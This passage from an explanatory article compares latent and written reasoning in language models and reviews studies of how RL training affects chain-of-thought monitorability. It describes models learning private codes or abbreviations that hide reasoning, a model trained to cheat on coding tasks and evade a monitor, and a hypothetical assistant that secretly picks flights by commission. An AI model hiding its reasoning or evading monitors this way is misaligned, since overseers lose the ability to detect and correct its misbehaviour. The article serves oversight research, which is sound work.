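| Ordinary written reasoning | 70.0 (15,730) | 93.4 (3,472) | 62.6 (6,301) | 82.0 (2,144) |
| Trained on shorter text | 73.3 (12,687) | 94.0 (3,014) | 61.1 (5,885) | 78.0 (1,817) |
| LaTER, untrained | 73.3 (10,661) | 97.2 (2,887) | 60.6 (4,445) | 79.6 (1,760) |
| LaTER, trained | 80.0 (10,575) | 96.4 (2,541) | 63.1 (3,885) | 82.8 (1,717) |

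The untrained version's gain on AIME 2025 is a single problem out of 30. Li and colleagues tested this version on seven benchmarks with each of three models, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in nine of the 21 comparisons, fell in nine and stayed the same in three, though the token count fell in 19. Using a fixed number of latent steps worked less well, reaching at most 63.3% on AIME 2025. They also found that entropy peaks at very different heights and times on different problems, so no single threshold works for all of them.

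The evidence for the trained version is better. It beat the control on all seven benchmarks and used 6% to 34% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, however, the control achieved more than half of the same saving over the ordinary model by writing less. A company could get that part of the saving while keeping all of the model's reasoning in words.

LaTER's output is mostly readable, since only about 40 latent steps precede thousands of written tokens. But the written part starts from cached vectors that nobody can read. If the booking assistant chose an airline during the latent phase, the text might contain a sound argument for that airline without revealing why the assistant never considered another. Deleting the latent cache would remove this risk, but it would also remove any benefit from the latent phase.

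### How training can change what words mean

A model trained on human writing starts out using words in roughly their ordinary sense. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, and the reasoning changes in whatever way raises the reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a network's other internal representations, which training also shapes to produce a rewarded output. A monitor uses the same text for another purpose, such as predicting misbehaviour, and an ordinary reward does nothing to preserve details that only the monitor needs.

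Suppose the booking assistant earns a higher reward for choosing refundable fares for business travellers. It could learn to write "checking the dates again" for them and "checking the dates" for everyone else, then pick the fare based on whether "again" appears. The sentence would still look normal, but its ordinary meaning would no longer contain the information used to choose the fare.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicts when training will make a model's reasoning harder to read by separating rewards for the output from rewards for the reasoning text. Readability suffers when text that describes the necessary computation would score badly on the reasoning reward. In one experiment, models had to track a series of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. The models began using abbreviations that no longer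 clearly showed what they were tracking. Requiring capital letters would be harmless, because a model can describe any plan in capitals. Rewarding sound reasoning steps can even help.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier studies found no hidden reasoning. However, they tested only two tasks and assumed the reasoning was transparent at the start.

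Rewarding only the output may not be safe. Anwar and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising outputs obscured the reasoning, and the effect carried over to new tasks. One plausible reason is that the same weights write both the reasoning and the answer. If a company penalised the assistant for mentioning commissions to customers, the assistant might also mention them less in its reasoning, and still choose flights by commission.

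### How much readability training removes

Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of a length penalty on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Another language model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed and whether a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the average score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48, while the reasoning shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. On competition maths, the score fell from 3.87 to 3.63.

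That is a fairly small loss for text a third as long, and it supports the idea that brief text can compete with vectors on efficiency. But an average could hide a chain that dropped the one relevant fact, such as the allergy.

They then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, and each pair earns

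$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model assigns to output $o_i$ after the prompt and reasoning $z_k$, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from other attempts. By itself, this could encourage a private code, since a code also makes the output predictable. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that giving old words new meanings is costly. The penalty wouldn't remove a code the model already had.

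On the science questions, this training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered 24% of the lost score. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and evade a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated far less, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 55% but also flagged 20% of honest solutions, compared with 4% with the penalty. Anwar and colleagues had deliberately damaged these models, and they leave open whether the method works on damage that arises naturally.

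Readable reasoning may also lose its influence on the answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises several studies in which rewarding correct answers raised accuracy without making the reasoning more faithful or causally important. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that models that handle images and text often became less faithful during such training. Adding a faithfulness reward helped keep reasoning and answers consistent, but models could still come to rely on shortcuts.

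Such rewards can also compete with accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-14B for both at once, but the two rewards seemed to cancel out and the model learned little. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of training models so that the information behind an answer has to pass through the written reasoning.

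The main evidence against the idea that training steadily erodes monitorability comes from OpenAI's December 2025 study. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability even in the largest models of the time, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Both findings fit the length-penalty results, since pressure to write less seems more dangerous to monitorability than pressure to answer well. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, whose lower monitorability still has no settled explanation. OpenAI has since released test data and code and added results for several older models to those models' system cards, so outsiders can at least compare successive releases.

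### Why gradients are riskier than samples

Training can put far more precise pressure on a readable point if error signals pass backwards through it. Suppose the assistant samples the word "peanut". Later steps receive that word whether its probability was 0.70 or 0.72. In basic reinforcement learning, the whole text $z$ gets a single reward $R$, and the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

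This makes a rewarded text more likely, but the reward doesn't indicate which word helped. Now suppose the assistant passes on a vector, or a weighted mixture of words, and training sends the error $L$ back through it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The gradient $\partial L / \partial z$ contains a separate correction for each number in $z$, so a 4,096-number vector gets 4,096 corrections. Training can then use small differences in those numbers, such as 0.70 versus 0.72, to carry extra information, as happens with leakage in concept bottlenecks. Sampling makes such codes harder to learn but doesn't rule them out, because the early natural language autoencoders that drifted into garble were learning from sampled text.

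LaTER's trained version has no direct target for the content of its latent steps. It learns what to put there from errors in the text and answer that follow, so the steps need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

FLaRe partly tests the risk. In a final stage of training, Ouali and colleagues sent the answer's error back through every refinement step. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1%, compared with 56.8% when they blocked the error at the finished vectors. They then swapped in vectors from a version of the question with one number changed. Among pairs that the model normally answered correctly, the answer followed the swapped vectors in 91% of cases before the final stage and 76% after it, because the model had come to rely more on the question itself.

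However, the vectors didn't become harder to decode. The decoder recovered all the expected intermediate results for 46.0% of questions before the final stage and 48.6% after it. One likely reason is that this stage also trained the vectors to match compressed versions of written solutions. The stage used new questions too, so the gradients may not account for the whole change in reliance.

### What the size of the gap means for each side

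The accuracy results are encouraging for people who want text bottlenecks. In the comparison by Ouali and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning beat every purely latent method on school maths at all three model sizes. A traveller wouldn't notice an extra fifth of a second, although a shopping platform with hundreds of millions of users might. If the delay stays this small, a company has little reason to give up readable reasoning, and shorter text could reduce the delay further.

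LaTER makes that position harder to defend, because its trained version was more accurate and cheaper to run than a model trained on the same text. If larger models show the same advantage, a rule that all reasoning must pass through words would require companies to accept worse answers and higher bills. Many would probably refuse, which would make it more important to limit the number of consecutive latent steps and to build translators that can reliably report a missing allergy.

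The published comparisons don't show which situation applies to the most capable systems. The purely latent methods here ran on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and LaTER's trained version ran on one of 14 billion. It would be more useful to train two versions of a much larger model with the same data and compute, one that reasons in brief text and one that mixes text with latent steps, and compare their accuracy, inference compute and monitorability.
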